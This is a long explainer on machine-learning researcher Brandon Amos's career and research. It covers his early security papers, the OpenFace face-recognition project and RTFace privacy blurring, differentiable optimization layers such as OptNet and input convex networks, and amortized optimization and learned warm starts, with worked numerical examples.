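# Brandon Amos: his research in optimization, machine learning and language-model safety

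## Who is Brandon Amos, and what was his early work?

Brandon Amos is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on optimization, the mathematics of finding the best values for a set of quantities. Much of his research builds optimization into neural networks, and since 2024 he has also published on ways to make language models misbehave. After six years at Meta, he joined Reflection AI in 2025. Reflection is a New York company that develops open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters the developer publishes for others to run and modify. It released the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company already has deals with several US government agencies.

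According to his CV, Amos earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Virginia Tech (2011 to 2014) and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University (2014 to 2019), where J. Zico Kolter advised him. He was a research scientist at Meta in New York from 2019 to 2025 and co-taught an applied machine-learning course at Cornell Tech in autumn 2024. The CV, last updated on 19 October 2025, lists the Meta job as over but does not yet mention Reflection. Meta's staff page still places him at FAIR, the company's AI research laboratory, but the page is out of date, since the newest paper on it is from December 2023.

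By the time of that update other researchers had cited his work more than 11,400 times.

### Some terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer. At first the parameters are random and the answers are useless. Training adjusts the parameters using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are, and a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.

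Suppose a toy network has one parameter, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². The gradient is 2(w − 3), which equals 4 at w = 5. Increasing w would therefore increase the loss, so a training step decreases w by a fraction of the gradient. If that fraction is 0.1, w falls to 4.6 and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. Real training repeats this step for millions or billions of parameters at once.

Solving an optimization problem means finding the values that make an objective as small or as large as possible, often within constraints. Training is one example, with the loss as the objective. Another is finding the shortest delivery routes that respect drivers' working hours. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, which is enough to let it write and answer questions. Neural networks vary widely in size. The face-recognition network that first made Amos well known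 has 3.7 million parameters, and Beam has 501 billion.

### Virginia Tech

As an undergraduate, Amos worked in three research groups, on compilers, mobile systems and optimization. In the mobile systems group, under Jules White, he wrote his first security paper, *Applying machine learning classifiers to dynamic Android malware detection at scale*, with Hamilton Turner and White for a 2013 conference on wireless communications. Amos was the first author, and the group published the software. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, in this case harmful and harmless apps. "Dynamic" detection means watching what an app does while it runs rather than inspecting its code.

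A second security paper came out in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2015, after he had left. The question in its title is whether manufacturing systems are "at risk of silent cyberattacks". The worry was that an intruder could make a factory produce bad parts without anyone noticing. Turner was the lead author, and Amos was fifth of six. Amos's work on attacking language models began nine years after the manufacturing paper, and its methods have little in common with those of the two security papers, so they were probably not the start of it.

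Amos's later research probably began in the optimization group, where he worked with Layne Watson and David Easterling on QNSTOP. This Fortran library minimizes noisy functions, which can give different values when evaluated twice at the same point. The group used this kind of method to fit the parameters of a model of how budding yeast cells divide. Amos was therefore doing numerical optimization before he met Kolter, though not yet with neural networks. The paper describing QNSTOP did not appear until 2020, six years after he graduated.

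### Mobile computing with Satyanarayanan

Amos began his doctorate in mobile systems rather than machine learning, working as a research assistant to Mahadev Satyanarayanan from 2014 to 2016. They have written a dozen papers together, many of them about cloudlets, which are small data centres placed close to the user. Phones and smart glasses are too weak to run heavy computer vision, and a distant cloud server may take too long to reply, so the device sends the work to a nearby cloudlet instead.

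One use for this was wearable cognitive assistance, in which a headset tracks what its wearer is doing and gives advice. The project poster *Wearable Cognitive Assistance*, by Satyanarayanan, Hebert and colleagues, describes software that first turns the camera image into a symbolic description, then works out what guidance to give. The National Science Foundation put about $2.8 million into the project from August 2015, according to the grant database Grantome, with health care training and product assembly among the intended uses. The same grant supported OpenFace, the face-recognition software that Amos built in this period.

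### OpenFace

Face recognition had improved very quickly by 2015, mostly inside large companies. Taigman (2014), in *DeepFace*, described a Facebook system trained on four million labelled photographs. Google researchers followed in 2015 with FaceNet, trained on hundreds of millions. Both companies published their methods and kept the data. Carnegie Mellon University's *OpenFace* (2015), first released on 13 October of that year, was an attempt to reproduce FaceNet in the open. (It has nothing to do with the facial behaviour toolkit that Baltrušaitis, Robinson and Morency, in *OpenFace*, released under the same name, which tracks expressions, head position and gaze.)

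Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan, in *OpenFace*, the project's homepage, set out the process in four steps:

1. A ready-made detector finds each face in the image and draws a box around it.
2. A second program locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture so that these land in about the same place every time, and crops it to 96 by 96 pixels.
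3. A neural network converts the cropped face into 128 numbers, which together mark a point on a sphere of radius 1 in 128 dimensions.
4. The software compares points. Two that lie close together probably belong to one person, and two far apart probably do not.

The second step aligns the faces to make up for a shortage of training data. Google's network could handle faces turned in different directions because it was trained on so many of them. Amos had about 500,000 images of some 10,000 people, from two public collections called CASIA-WebFace and FaceScrub, and aligning the faces first reduced what the network had to learn.

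The third step is where the training happens. Nobody tells the network what the 128 numbers should stand for. It sees photographs in threes: an anchor, a second picture of the same person, and a picture of someone else. Write d(same) for the distance between the anchor and its match, and d(other) for the distance between the anchor and the stranger. The loss for the three is then

max(0, d(same)² − d(other)² + m)

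where m is a fixed margin. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and the gradient pulls the matching pair together and pushes the stranger away. Once the stranger is farther off than the match by the full margin, the loss is zero and that trio has nothing more to teach. The useful result is that the network never has to retrain for a new person. A handful of reference photographs will do; The Next Web (2015) reported the developers' figure of ten.

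The first release of OpenFace was not very accurate. It scored 76.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard test of the time, in which a system must decide whether two photographs show the same person. Guessing scores 50%. Three months later, in the release post *OpenFace 0.2.0* (2016), Amos announced a score of 92.9% and credited the improvement to the ideas and code of Bartosz Ludwiczuk, a contributor on the project's mailing list.

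Ludwiczuk had noticed that the original code wasted computation. A training batch with 20 photographs of each of 15 people, for example, contains 300 images but allows 2,850 ways to choose an anchor and its match. The original code ran three copies of the network, one for each picture in a trio, and the graphics card could hold only 100 trios at a time. Covering every combination would have taken 29 passes, repeatedly processing the same 300 images, so the code used only two random pictures per person. Ludwiczuk instead ran each of the 300 images through a single network once, then assembled the 2,850 trios from the results. Training time fell from a week to a day.

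OpenFace's 92.9% accuracy was lower than FaceNet's 99.63%, which OpenFace's *Models and Accuracies* page lists for comparison, and the 97.35% Facebook had reported in 2014. OpenFace got about one pair in 14 wrong, and FaceNet about one in 270. For 58 of the 13,233 photographs in the test, the software could not find the face or its landmarks, so the developers substituted versions that someone else had already aligned. Amos blamed the remaining gap on lack of data. That is surely a large part of it, but OpenFace had improved from 76% through better training on public data, so lack of data was not the only thing limiting the system's accuracy.

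The same page lists two other projects that were more accurate than OpenFace, scoring above 97%. One barred commercial use and the other had no licence, whereas anyone could use OpenFace for any purpose under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That licence, along with working demos and documentation, probably explains OpenFace's popularity better than its accuracy does. In October 2025 it had 15,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, about 40% of the total for all the projects on Amos's CV.

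The network took 59 milliseconds per face on an eight-core processor and 14 on a graphics card. Processing a whole photograph took much longer, roughly 0.75 to 1.5 seconds for the two examples in *OpenFace 0.2.0*. Most of that time must have gone to finding the face, since alignment had become nearly instant by then.

Amos, Ludwiczuk and Satyanarayanan described the project in *OpenFace*, a Carnegie Mellon technical report (CMU-CS-16-118) published in June 2016. Newer systems have since surpassed its results. One freely available model in the documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks, scores 98.8% on the same test and represents each face with 512 numbers. The test is no longer informative because the best systems already had almost perfect scores ten years ago. In harder tests, a system must pick a person out from among as many as a million others.

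The homepage included the request "please use responsibly". The developers wrote that they did not support uses that violate privacy or security, and that their own aim was to help cognitively impaired people make sense of the world around them. The licence did not enforce this, and the homepage listed a home surveillance dashboard among notable related projects.

### Hiding faces by recognizing them

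Satyanarayanan's group had already considered camera privacy in an earlier paper, *Scalable Crowd Sourcing of Video from Mobile Devices*, which used the word "denaturing" for automatically removing sensitive material from video. Wang, Amos and colleagues (2017) applied OpenFace to the problem in *A Scalable and Privacy-Aware IoT Service for Live Video Analytics*. Their system, RTFace, blurs some faces in live video and leaves others visible, according to a policy based on people's identities. It also provides a secure way to reveal a hidden face later if someone has a good reason to see it.

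The obstacle was speed, because video at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame. Carnegie Mellon University's *FaceSwap Architecture* page lists around 200 milliseconds for detecting and recognizing a face in a sister system built on OpenFace, but only 15 for tracking one from frame to frame. RTFace also relies on tracking being faster. It recognizes a face only occasionally and tracks it in between, so the blurring can keep up with the full frame rate.

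The design is awkward because a camera that hides people by identity has to identify them first. Recognition mistakes also matter more here than in a photo album. If the rule is to blur certain people, the software exposes a face it was meant to protect each time it fails to recognize one of them. Blurring everybody except a chosen few is safer, because most failures then leave a face hidden. Newer tools such as InsightFace's *PrivateFrame* offer this option, and *Real-Time Face Blur*, by Aggarwal, Degen and colleagues, does it faster than real time on an ordinary laptop.

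The paper won the Best Paper Award at the ACM Multimedia Systems conference in Taipei in June 2017, according to *Report from ACM MMSys 2017* (Timmerer, 2017). Junjue Wang was the first author and Amos the second; the others were Anupam Das, Padmanabhan Pillai, Norman Sadeh and Satyanarayanan. Most of the team carried on without Amos. *Assisting Users in a World Full of Cameras* (Das, Degeling and colleagues, 2017) described a service, then in early trials on two campuses, that told people about nearby cameras and let them choose whether to have their faces hidden.

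### The move to machine learning

By then Amos had changed fields. In 2016 he moved to Kolter's group to work on machine learning and optimization, and he wrote his thesis there on putting optimization problems inside neural networks. He held a National Science Foundation fellowship until 2019.

He also did two research internships. In 2017 he worked with Nando de Freitas and Misha Denil at Google DeepMind in London on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The three and seven colleagues published *Learning Awareness Models* the following year. They found that a network trained only to predict the sensations of a simulated body, such as a hand, came to represent the objects the body was touching. In 2018 he worked on computer vision with Vladlen Koltun at Intel Labs in Santa Clara. *The Limited Multi-Label Projection Layer*, a 2019 paper with Koltun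 and Kolter, combined computer vision with the optimization work he was doing at Carnegie Mellon.

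## What did his doctorate with Zico Kolter contribute?

Amos's work with Kolter builds on the idea that a layer of a neural network can be an optimization problem. An ordinary layer only does simple arithmetic on its inputs, while a differentiable optimization layer uses them to set up a small optimization problem and outputs the solution. To pass gradients back through this layer during training, the software must compute how the solution would change if the problem changed slightly. Amos spent most of his doctorate finding efficient ways to do this and uses for these layers. His thesis, *Differentiable Optimization-Based Modeling for Machine Learning* (2019), collects the work. Koltun, his host at Intel Labs, sat on the thesis committee.

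Some standard layers already fit the description. One of the most common replaces every negative number with zero, which is the same as finding the closest non-negative number. In the lecture slides *Optimization-Based Modeling for Machine Learning*, Amos (2022) also derived the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, as the solution of a small optimization problem. These problems are easy because their solutions have formulas, but most optimization problems have no such formula.

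### OptNet

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, worked out the method for quadratic programs. The layer has to

minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

Here z is the list of numbers to solve for, which becomes the layer's output. Q and q define the objective, A and b define equations that z must satisfy, and G and h define limits it must not exceed. Any of these six can be a learned parameter or depend on the previous layer.

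The solution satisfies these equations, part of what mathematicians call the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

- Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0
- Az − b = 0
- λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for each limit i

The new quantities ν and λ are multipliers, which measure how hard each constraint pushes on the solution. In the first equation, those pushes balance the pull of the objective. Under the last equation, a limit can push only when the solution lies exactly on it, and the limit is then called active. The multipliers in λ cannot be negative.

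Implicit differentiation relies on the fact that when the problem changes slightly, for example when q changes by a tiny amount dq, z, ν and λ must change so that all three equations still hold. This condition gives a system of linear equations, and solving it gives the gradient. The calculation doesn't use the steps the solver took to reach z. The older alternative, unrolling, differentiates through every step, so it needs more computation as the number of steps grows.

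### How an active constraint can stop learning

A problem with one variable shows both how this works and where it fails. Suppose the layer must minimise ½z² − θz subject to z ≤ 1, where θ comes from the rest of the network. The conditions are z − θ + λ = 0 and λ(z − 1) = 0. After a small change in θ they become

dz − dθ + dλ = 0 and λdz + (z − 1)dλ = 0

At θ = 0.4 the solution is z = 0.4. The limit is inactive, so λ = 0. The second equation then gives dλ = 0, and the first gives dz = dθ. The derivative is 1, so if θ rises a little, z rises by the same amount.

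At θ = 1.5 the limit holds z at 1, and the multiplier is 0.5. Since z − 1 is now zero, the second equation reduces to 0.5dz = 0, so the derivative is 0.

Suppose the right answer is 0.8 and the loss is (z − 0.8)². At θ = 0.4 the gradient is −0.8, so training raises θ toward 0.8. At θ = 1.5 the output is also wrong, but the gradient is 0.4 × 0 = 0, so training leaves θ where it is, even though lowering it to 0.8 would remove the error.

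An active constraint does not always have this effect. If the network can also learn the limit, the derivative of z with respect to that limit is 1, and training can lower the limit. With more variables, the solution can often still move along a single active constraint. Learning stops when the active constraints leave the solution no room to move and the network cannot adjust them. Amos and Kolter proved that, under mild conditions, an OptNet layer has a derivative at almost every setting of its parameters, but this does not prevent the problem, because the derivative can be zero.

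### What OptNet learned

The main demonstration used Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. A computer can easily solve these puzzles when given the rules, but Amos and Kolter withheld them. They gave the network only 9,000 puzzles with their solutions, then tested it on 1,000 others. Each puzzle became 64 numbers, four for each cell, with a 1 marking a known digit. The layer was a general quadratic program that had to learn its equations, Az = b.

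For comparison, they also trained a network with ten convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. It fitted the training puzzles but did much worse on new ones. The OptNet network learned most of the rules within three passes through the data and did far better on new puzzles. The test was small, though. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist, so most of the new puzzles probably had the same solutions as puzzles in the training set.

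A less famous experiment in the same paper, on removing noise from signals made of flat steps, gives a better idea of when the method helps. Total variation denoising, a standard technique that already works by solving an optimization problem, had an error of 16.5 on test signals. An ordinary neural network had an error of 29.8. An OptNet layer that started from random values did worst, at 53.3, but one that started from the standard technique and then adjusted it reduced the error to 14.4. In this case the layer improved a problem that people had already formulated well, but did badly when it had to learn one from scratch. Amos and Kolter acknowledged that the layers needed more tuning than usual.

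They also had to make the layers fast enough to train. Their solver handled many problems at once on a graphics card. It solved 128 problems with 100 variables each in 0.18 seconds, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds on a four-core processor. Computing the gradients took almost no extra time, because the solver had already done the slowest part of the matrix calculation. But solving time grew with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the number of variables and constraints meant about eight times the work. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at under 1,000 variables.

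### Input convex neural networks

OptNet's objective is always quadratic, which limits what it can express. In *Input Convex Neural Networks*, Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) had already tried using a neural network as the objective. An ordinary network has many low points, and a solver can get stuck at one that isn't the lowest. A convex function avoids this because a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any point lower than its surroundings is the lowest overall.

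An input convex neural network computes each layer as

next z = g(Wz + Vy + b)

where y is the input, z the previous layer, g a simple function, and W, V and b are parameters. The output is convex in y if every weight in W is zero or positive and g is convex and never decreasing. The proof takes two steps. Adding convex functions together with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying a convex, non-decreasing g to the result keeps it convex. The usual choice of g, which replaces negative numbers with zero, already qualifies.

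For example, max(0, y) + max(0, −y) equals |y|, which has a single lowest point at y = 0. If the two weights joining these pieces were −1 instead of +1, the result would be −|y|, which has a peak there instead. The weights in V can have either sign, because a straight line is convex whichever way it slopes. They also carry the input directly to every layer, which partly makes up for the restriction on W.

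A second version is convex in only some of its inputs. Given part of a photograph, for instance, it can fill in the missing pixels by searching for the values that minimise its output. The guarantee covers only this search, and training the network is still non-convex. Each prediction also takes several steps, whereas an ordinary network needs one pass.

Convexity also limits what a network can express. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but no convex cost can rate both routes as good and the route through the middle as bad. This limit matters less when the true function is convex. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) cites a proof that large enough input-convex networks can approximate any convex function, and uses these networks to check whether a power grid can survive equipment failures. *Input convex neural networks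 as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) continues research on using them inside larger optimization problems.

### Training forecasts on the decisions they lead to

The most practical result of the doctorate was in electricity scheduling. A grid operator forecasts demand and then solves an optimization problem to decide how much power to generate. Engineers normally train the forecast for accuracy alone, although some errors cost far more than others. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (2017), Priya Donti, Amos and Kolter instead trained it on the cost of the resulting decision, by passing gradients back through the scheduling problem. Yoshua Bengio had tuned a model of financial prices on trading returns in a 1997 paper, which they named as a forerunner.

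They used more than eight years of real grid data, seven for training and 1.75 for testing. Each day the system scheduled generation for the next 24 hours, and output could change only so much from one hour to the next. The penalty per unit was 100 times as large for a shortage as for an excess, apart from a smaller penalty for any mismatch. Averaged over ten runs, training the forecasting model to minimize the schedule's total penalty made that penalty 38.6% lower than training it for accuracy did, even though its forecasts were less accurate. Both systems used the same scheduler, which already accounted for the penalties, so the gain came from making forecasting errors where they did less harm.

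The costs were stand-ins for an operator's real costs, so 38.6% is not an estimate of actual savings. The advantage over a simpler remedy, giving more weight to costly examples during training, was only 8.6%. In a second test, on when to charge and discharge a battery, the improvements were not statistically significant. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, conventional training did better when its model of demand had the right form. This makes sense, since a perfect forecast would be best for any decision. The method helps when the model's errors affect the decision, which in practice is most of the time.

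Many decisions are all-or-nothing, however, and their gradient is usually zero, as in the earlier example. In the knapsack problem, for instance, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A slightly higher estimate of one item's value usually leaves the choice unchanged, but occasionally changes it abruptly. The derivative of the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps.

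In *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), Silvestri, Berden and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to the predictions during training. The software draws a noisy prediction, solves the problem, and measures the loss. It then makes predictions that led to low losses more likely and those that led to high losses less likely. The method never requires differentiating the solver, so it works with any kind of problem. Amos was one of the paper's eight authors, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version in 2026.

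In the one-variable example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 around θ = 1.5 puts about one draw in 20 below the limit, where z can move again. The average loss then has a slope of about 0.007, so training would lower θ, as it should, but very slowly. But with a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope is about −0.02, and training would wrongly raise θ. Silvestri and colleagues let the network learn the amount of noise, which tended to fall during training.

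On a knapsack problem with 50 items of unknown value, their method fell 0.9% short of the best possible result, compared with 2.2% for a model trained for accuracy. Two specialised methods did better, at 0.2% and 0.3%, and needed about 40 passes through the data instead of 150. Their method did best when the items' weights were unknown, which put the uncertainty in the constraints. In that case it beat both the accuracy-trained model and CombOptNet, a method Amos had co-authored in 2021. The gradient estimates are still noisy, and all the tests used synthetic data.

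### Learning to control

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, then replans from the resulting state. It needs a model of how the system moves and a cost function for scoring plans, and engineers usually tune at least the cost function by hand. In *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018), Amos and Kolter, with Jimenez, Sacks and Boots, showed how to learn both.

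The controller solves a hard planning problem by repeatedly solving simpler approximations of it until the answer stops changing. Solving one more problem of the simpler kind then gives the gradient, however many rounds came before.

The experiments were modest, using only a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart. The learner had to imitate an expert controller's actions, and it nearly always did much better than an ordinary neural network with the same data. In one test, friction and wind acted on the expert's pendulum, but the learner's model could not represent them. Fitting the model to the pendulum's movements gave slightly better predictions, but training it directly on the expert's actions gave better imitation. The grid experiment had the same result.

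The method was not reliable, though. Even in the simplest test, with linear motion, training recovered the true model from only four of eight random starts and got stuck in the others. The gradients are usually wrong if the controller doesn't converge on a solution, which often happens when the model of motion is a neural network. Researchers still use the approach. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) makes such a controller the last stage of a neural network and uses a newer solver that handles large batches on a graphics card, though the result is still slower than a plain network.

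### Making the layers easier and cheaper to use

Until 2019, anyone who wanted an optimization layer had to rewrite their problem by hand in a rigid standard form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) automated this rewriting. Kolter was also an author, and the other four were from Stanford, including Stephen Boyd, co-author of a standard textbook on convex optimization. Amos had moved to Facebook by the time the paper came out, but he listed the project among his doctoral contributions in his thesis defence slides.

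Users describe a problem in CVXPY, a Python tool whose notation is close to ordinary mathematics. The software translates the problem into the standard form, solves it, and translates the solution back. Rules about how users may write the problem ensure that both translations are linear operations, so only the solving step needs implicit differentiation. The rules forbid multiplying two parameters, for example, though users can get around that with a small rewrite. The layers cover a much wider range of convex problems than OptNet and work in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning toolkits of the time.

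They remained computationally demanding. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2025) found in *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* that the 2019 software ran out of memory on problems with 1,000 variables. Amos, by then at Reflection AI, was one of the five authors. Their method avoids the large system of equations that implicit differentiation requires. It solves the problem once, nudges the objective in the direction that would reduce the loss, solves the problem again, and calculates the gradient from the change in the solution.

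In the one-variable example at θ = 0.4, the loss falls at a rate of 0.8 as z rises. A nudge of 0.01 times that rate moves the solution from 0.4 to 0.408. Dividing this 0.008 shift by 0.01 gives 0.8, the size of the gradient found earlier. In their tests, training progressed about as well as with exact gradients, and memory use stayed nearly constant as problems grew.

At θ = 1.5 the method gives a gradient of zero, as implicit differentiation does, because it holds active constraints in place during the second solve and z cannot move. It therefore reduces the computation needed for gradients but does not make them more informative. The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the objective curves upward everywhere and that the software correctly identifies the active constraints. Each training step still requires solving the original problem and then the altered one. On quadratic programs, OptNet's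 solver, then eight years old, still computed gradients faster once it had a solution, although in one of the tests it took much longer to find that solution. The main comparison ran on ordinary processors, but Amos and Kolter had built their solver for graphics cards.

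## What did he work on at Meta, and how does learned optimization work?

Training an optimization layer means solving thousands of problems that differ only slightly, and a standard solver starts each one from scratch. Much of Amos's research at Meta was on amortized optimization, which aims to avoid this repeated work by training a model to predict the solutions to a family of similar problems. "Amortized" means that the computation used for training is spread over all the problems the model later helps to solve. His main work on the subject is *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), which *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning* published in 2023. It argues that researchers in statistics, robotics and several other fields had developed the same method separately, often under different names.

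The tutorial writes the family of problems as

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

Here x is the context that describes the particular problem, y is the quantity to choose, and f is the objective. "Argmin" means the value of y that makes f smallest. For a robot, x might be the positions and speeds of its joints, y the torques of its motors, and f the cost of a movement. A solver searches for y*(x) each time x changes. An amortized model, written ŷ(x), predicts the answer directly from x.

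Predicting a solution can be much faster than searching for it with an optimizer. One of the tutorial's tests uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. A general-purpose optimizer took about 8 seconds to find good compressed descriptions for 1,024 handwritten digits. The network predicted equally good ones in 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos gives as a 25,000-fold speed-up. The speed-up for controlling a simulated humanoid was about 1,000-fold. Neither figure includes training time, and both speed-ups would probably have been smaller against a specialised solver.

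### Training on solutions or on the objective

One way to train the model is regression. A solver first computes y*(x) for many values of x, and training then reduces the average squared distance between the prediction ŷ(x) and the solution y*(x). The alternative is to use the objective as the loss, so training reduces the average value of f(ŷ(x); x) and needs no precomputed solutions.

A simple example is the objective f = ½(y − x)², which is minimized at y = x. If a model predicts y as θx, the right value of θ is 1. When x is equally often 1 or 2, x² averages 2.5, so the gradient of the average objective with respect to θ is 2.5(θ − 1). With a step size of 0.2, each training step halves the distance between θ and 1, so θ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

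For a new problem, x = 3, the model now predicts 2.25, and the true answer is 3. A solver can start from that prediction and refine it. Gradient descent on y, again with a step size of 0.2, then gets within 0.1 of the answer in 10 steps, compared with 16 if it starts from zero. Getting within 0.01 takes 20 steps instead of 26. The prediction saves six steps in both cases, which is a smaller share of the total when the answer must be more accurate.

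Regression would have led to the same θ here, because the squared error is twice the objective. The two methods differ when a problem has several solutions. For example, the function f = (y² − 1)² is smallest at both y = 1 and y = −1. If each solution makes up half the training data, regression minimizes its error by predicting their average, 0, which is a local maximum of f and the worst answer between the two solutions. Training on the objective avoids this unless the prediction is exactly 0, where the gradient is zero. At y = 0.5, the gradient is −1.5, which pushes the prediction up toward 1.

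Regression has advantages too. Known solutions give the model the best answer directly, while the objective's gradient gives only the local slope and can lead to a poor local minimum. Regression also suits problems where evaluating f takes a lot of computation, provided it is feasible to compute the solutions first.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Suppose bakeries at positions 0 and 1 each supply a different café, the cafés are at 2 and 3, and the cost is the squared distance. Sending bread from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3 costs 4 + 4 = 8. Swapping the destinations costs 9 + 1 = 10.

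In *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022), Amos, Luise and colleagues trained networks to predict solutions to optimal transport problems. One test involved turning one handwritten digit into another by moving ink between pixels. Each image has 784 pixels, so a full plan for moving the ink has more than 600,000 entries, and its rows and columns must add up correctly. The network instead predicts one number per pixel, and formulas are used to calculate the plan from those numbers. The Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard solver, then refines the result.

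On the digits, solving time fell from 4.5 to 2.3 milliseconds. On a second problem, which matched supply points on the Earth's land with demand that followed population density, it fell from 0.88 to 0.078 seconds, an 11-fold speedup. Both comparisons are with a solver that starts from zeros. An existing method for choosing a better starting point took 0.56 seconds on the second problem, so the speedup over that method was sevenfold.

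Continuous distributions are harder, because no finite list of prices will do. A network has to represent a price function f, and researchers often use Amos's input convex neural networks for this. Training f requires its convex conjugate:

f*(y) = max over x of (xy − f(x))

For instance, if f(x) = x², the best x is y/2. The transport map is the gradient of f, which here doubles every position, and halving y reverses it. Training has to solve this inner problem for every sample in every batch. Earlier researchers had tried predicting the solution instead of computing it, but a poor prediction makes the training objective look better than it is, and training can then diverge.

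In *On amortizing convex conjugates for optimal transport* (Amos, 2022), he kept the prediction but had a solver finish it. He tested this on a benchmark with known correct maps in 2 to 256 dimensions, averaging over ten runs. In 256 dimensions, a network trained on the objective had an error above 100% without the solver and 0.59% with it, compared with 2.6% for the best earlier result. Across the eight problem sizes, the best error fell by a factor of 1.5 to 4.4. With the solver, training the predictor on solutions or on the objective made little difference.

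In the same results, however, input convex neural networks did worse than unrestricted ones at seven of the eight sizes. Amos also found that a small change to the learning rate or the network's activation function could stop every method from converging.

Much of his work with Samuel Cohen, Yaron Lipman and Ricky Chen was also about transport. Cohen co-wrote *Meta Optimal Transport*, and he and Lipman worked with Amos on *Riemannian Convex Potential Maps* (2021), which is about transport over curved spaces such as spheres. Chen and Lipman also co-wrote *Multisample Flow Matching* (2023) with him, about models that generate data by gradually transforming random noise. The method pairs noise with data by solving small transport problems, which makes the paths between them straighter. Chen co-wrote ten of the papers in Amos's CV, including *TaskMet* (2023), which returned to Amos's doctoral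 theme of training a model for the task it serves.

### Learned warm starts

A warm start is a good initial guess for a solver. In *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Sambharya, Hall, Amos and Bartolomeo Stellato of Princeton trained networks to supply one. During training, they run the solver for a set number of steps from the network's guess, measure the error at the end, and pass gradients back through those steps. The network therefore learns guesses that lead to a small error after those steps, which are not always the guesses closest to the solution.

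A small experiment shows why that matters. In a problem with 20 variables, ten varied a lot between instances but were easy for the solver to correct, and the other ten varied little but converged slowly. A network trained without solver steps concentrated on the first ten and needed 76 steps to reach a rough solution, compared with 57 from an untrained guess. A network trained with five solver steps included needed only one. At stricter tolerances, the saving stayed at about 226 steps, much as in the earlier example with θ.

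The more realistic test was steering a simulated quadcopter along a path, using 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each with 550 variables and 600 constraints. The table gives the average number of solver steps needed to reach a given residual, which measures how much one more step would change the answer.

| Starting point | Residual 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained guess | 682 | 2,262 | 9,958 |
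| Solution of the most similar training problem | 127 | 1,210 | 6,573 |
| Previous solution, shifted by one time step | 115 | 1,416 | 6,906 |
| Learned, with 60 solver steps in training | 50 | 277 | 5,681 |
| Learned, with 15 solver steps in training | 79 | 5,728 | 14,000 |

The version trained with 60 steps was clearly the fastest at moderate accuracy. With the tolerance set to 0.001, a fast implementation of the solver took 0.77 milliseconds using this version, compared with 4.69 milliseconds starting from the solution to the most similar training problem and 12 milliseconds starting from the untrained guess. At the highest accuracy tested, the trained version's lead over the most similar problem was proportionally smaller, at 63 milliseconds compared with 76.

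Both learned versions in the table were trained on the residual, without known solutions. The one trained with only 15 steps, shown in the last row, produced guesses that looked good early but then converged very slowly. Networks trained on known solutions were more consistent, and all five versions of them reached a residual of 0.001 in 596 to 673 steps.

### Unfamiliar problems and the cost of training

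A model can predict badly when a problem is unlike those it trained on. Amos and colleagues suggested solving such cases again from scratch. For many problems, the software can detect a bad prediction with little computation by checking the residual. If the problem is convex and the solver converges from any starting point, a bad guess slows the solver but does not make the final answer wrong. That is a good reason to learn the starting point rather than the solver's steps. Amos and Shobha Venkataraman had tried learning the steps in 2021, but learned steps may never converge unless the software can fall back on a standard method.

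Sambharya and colleagues also proved generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. The strongest bound covers solvers that shrink the distance between any two starting points by a factor of at least β at every step, where β is less than 1. Leaving out logarithmic terms, it says that with high probability

average residual on new problems ≤ average residual on training problems + βᵗ(2γ + C/√N)

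Here t is the number of solver steps, N is the number of training problems, and γ is an adjustable margin. C depends on the network's weights and on how far its guesses can be from a solution, and it grows as γ shrinks. More solver steps reduce the whole gap, including the part that more training problems don't reduce. In the example with θ, β is 0.8, so 20 steps shrink the gap to about 1% of its starting size.

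The bound assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. It would not cover x = 3 for a model trained only on 1 and 2, so the protection there comes entirely from the solver.

Neither remedy makes up for the time spent on training. Each warm-start experiment took up to five hours to train. At a tolerance of 0.001, the quadcopter model saved about 11 milliseconds per problem compared with the untrained guess, so it would have to solve about 1.6 million problems to save five hours. That is about 22 hours of flight at 20 plans per second. A drone's designer may gladly accept this, since the drone needs each new plan quickly during flight.

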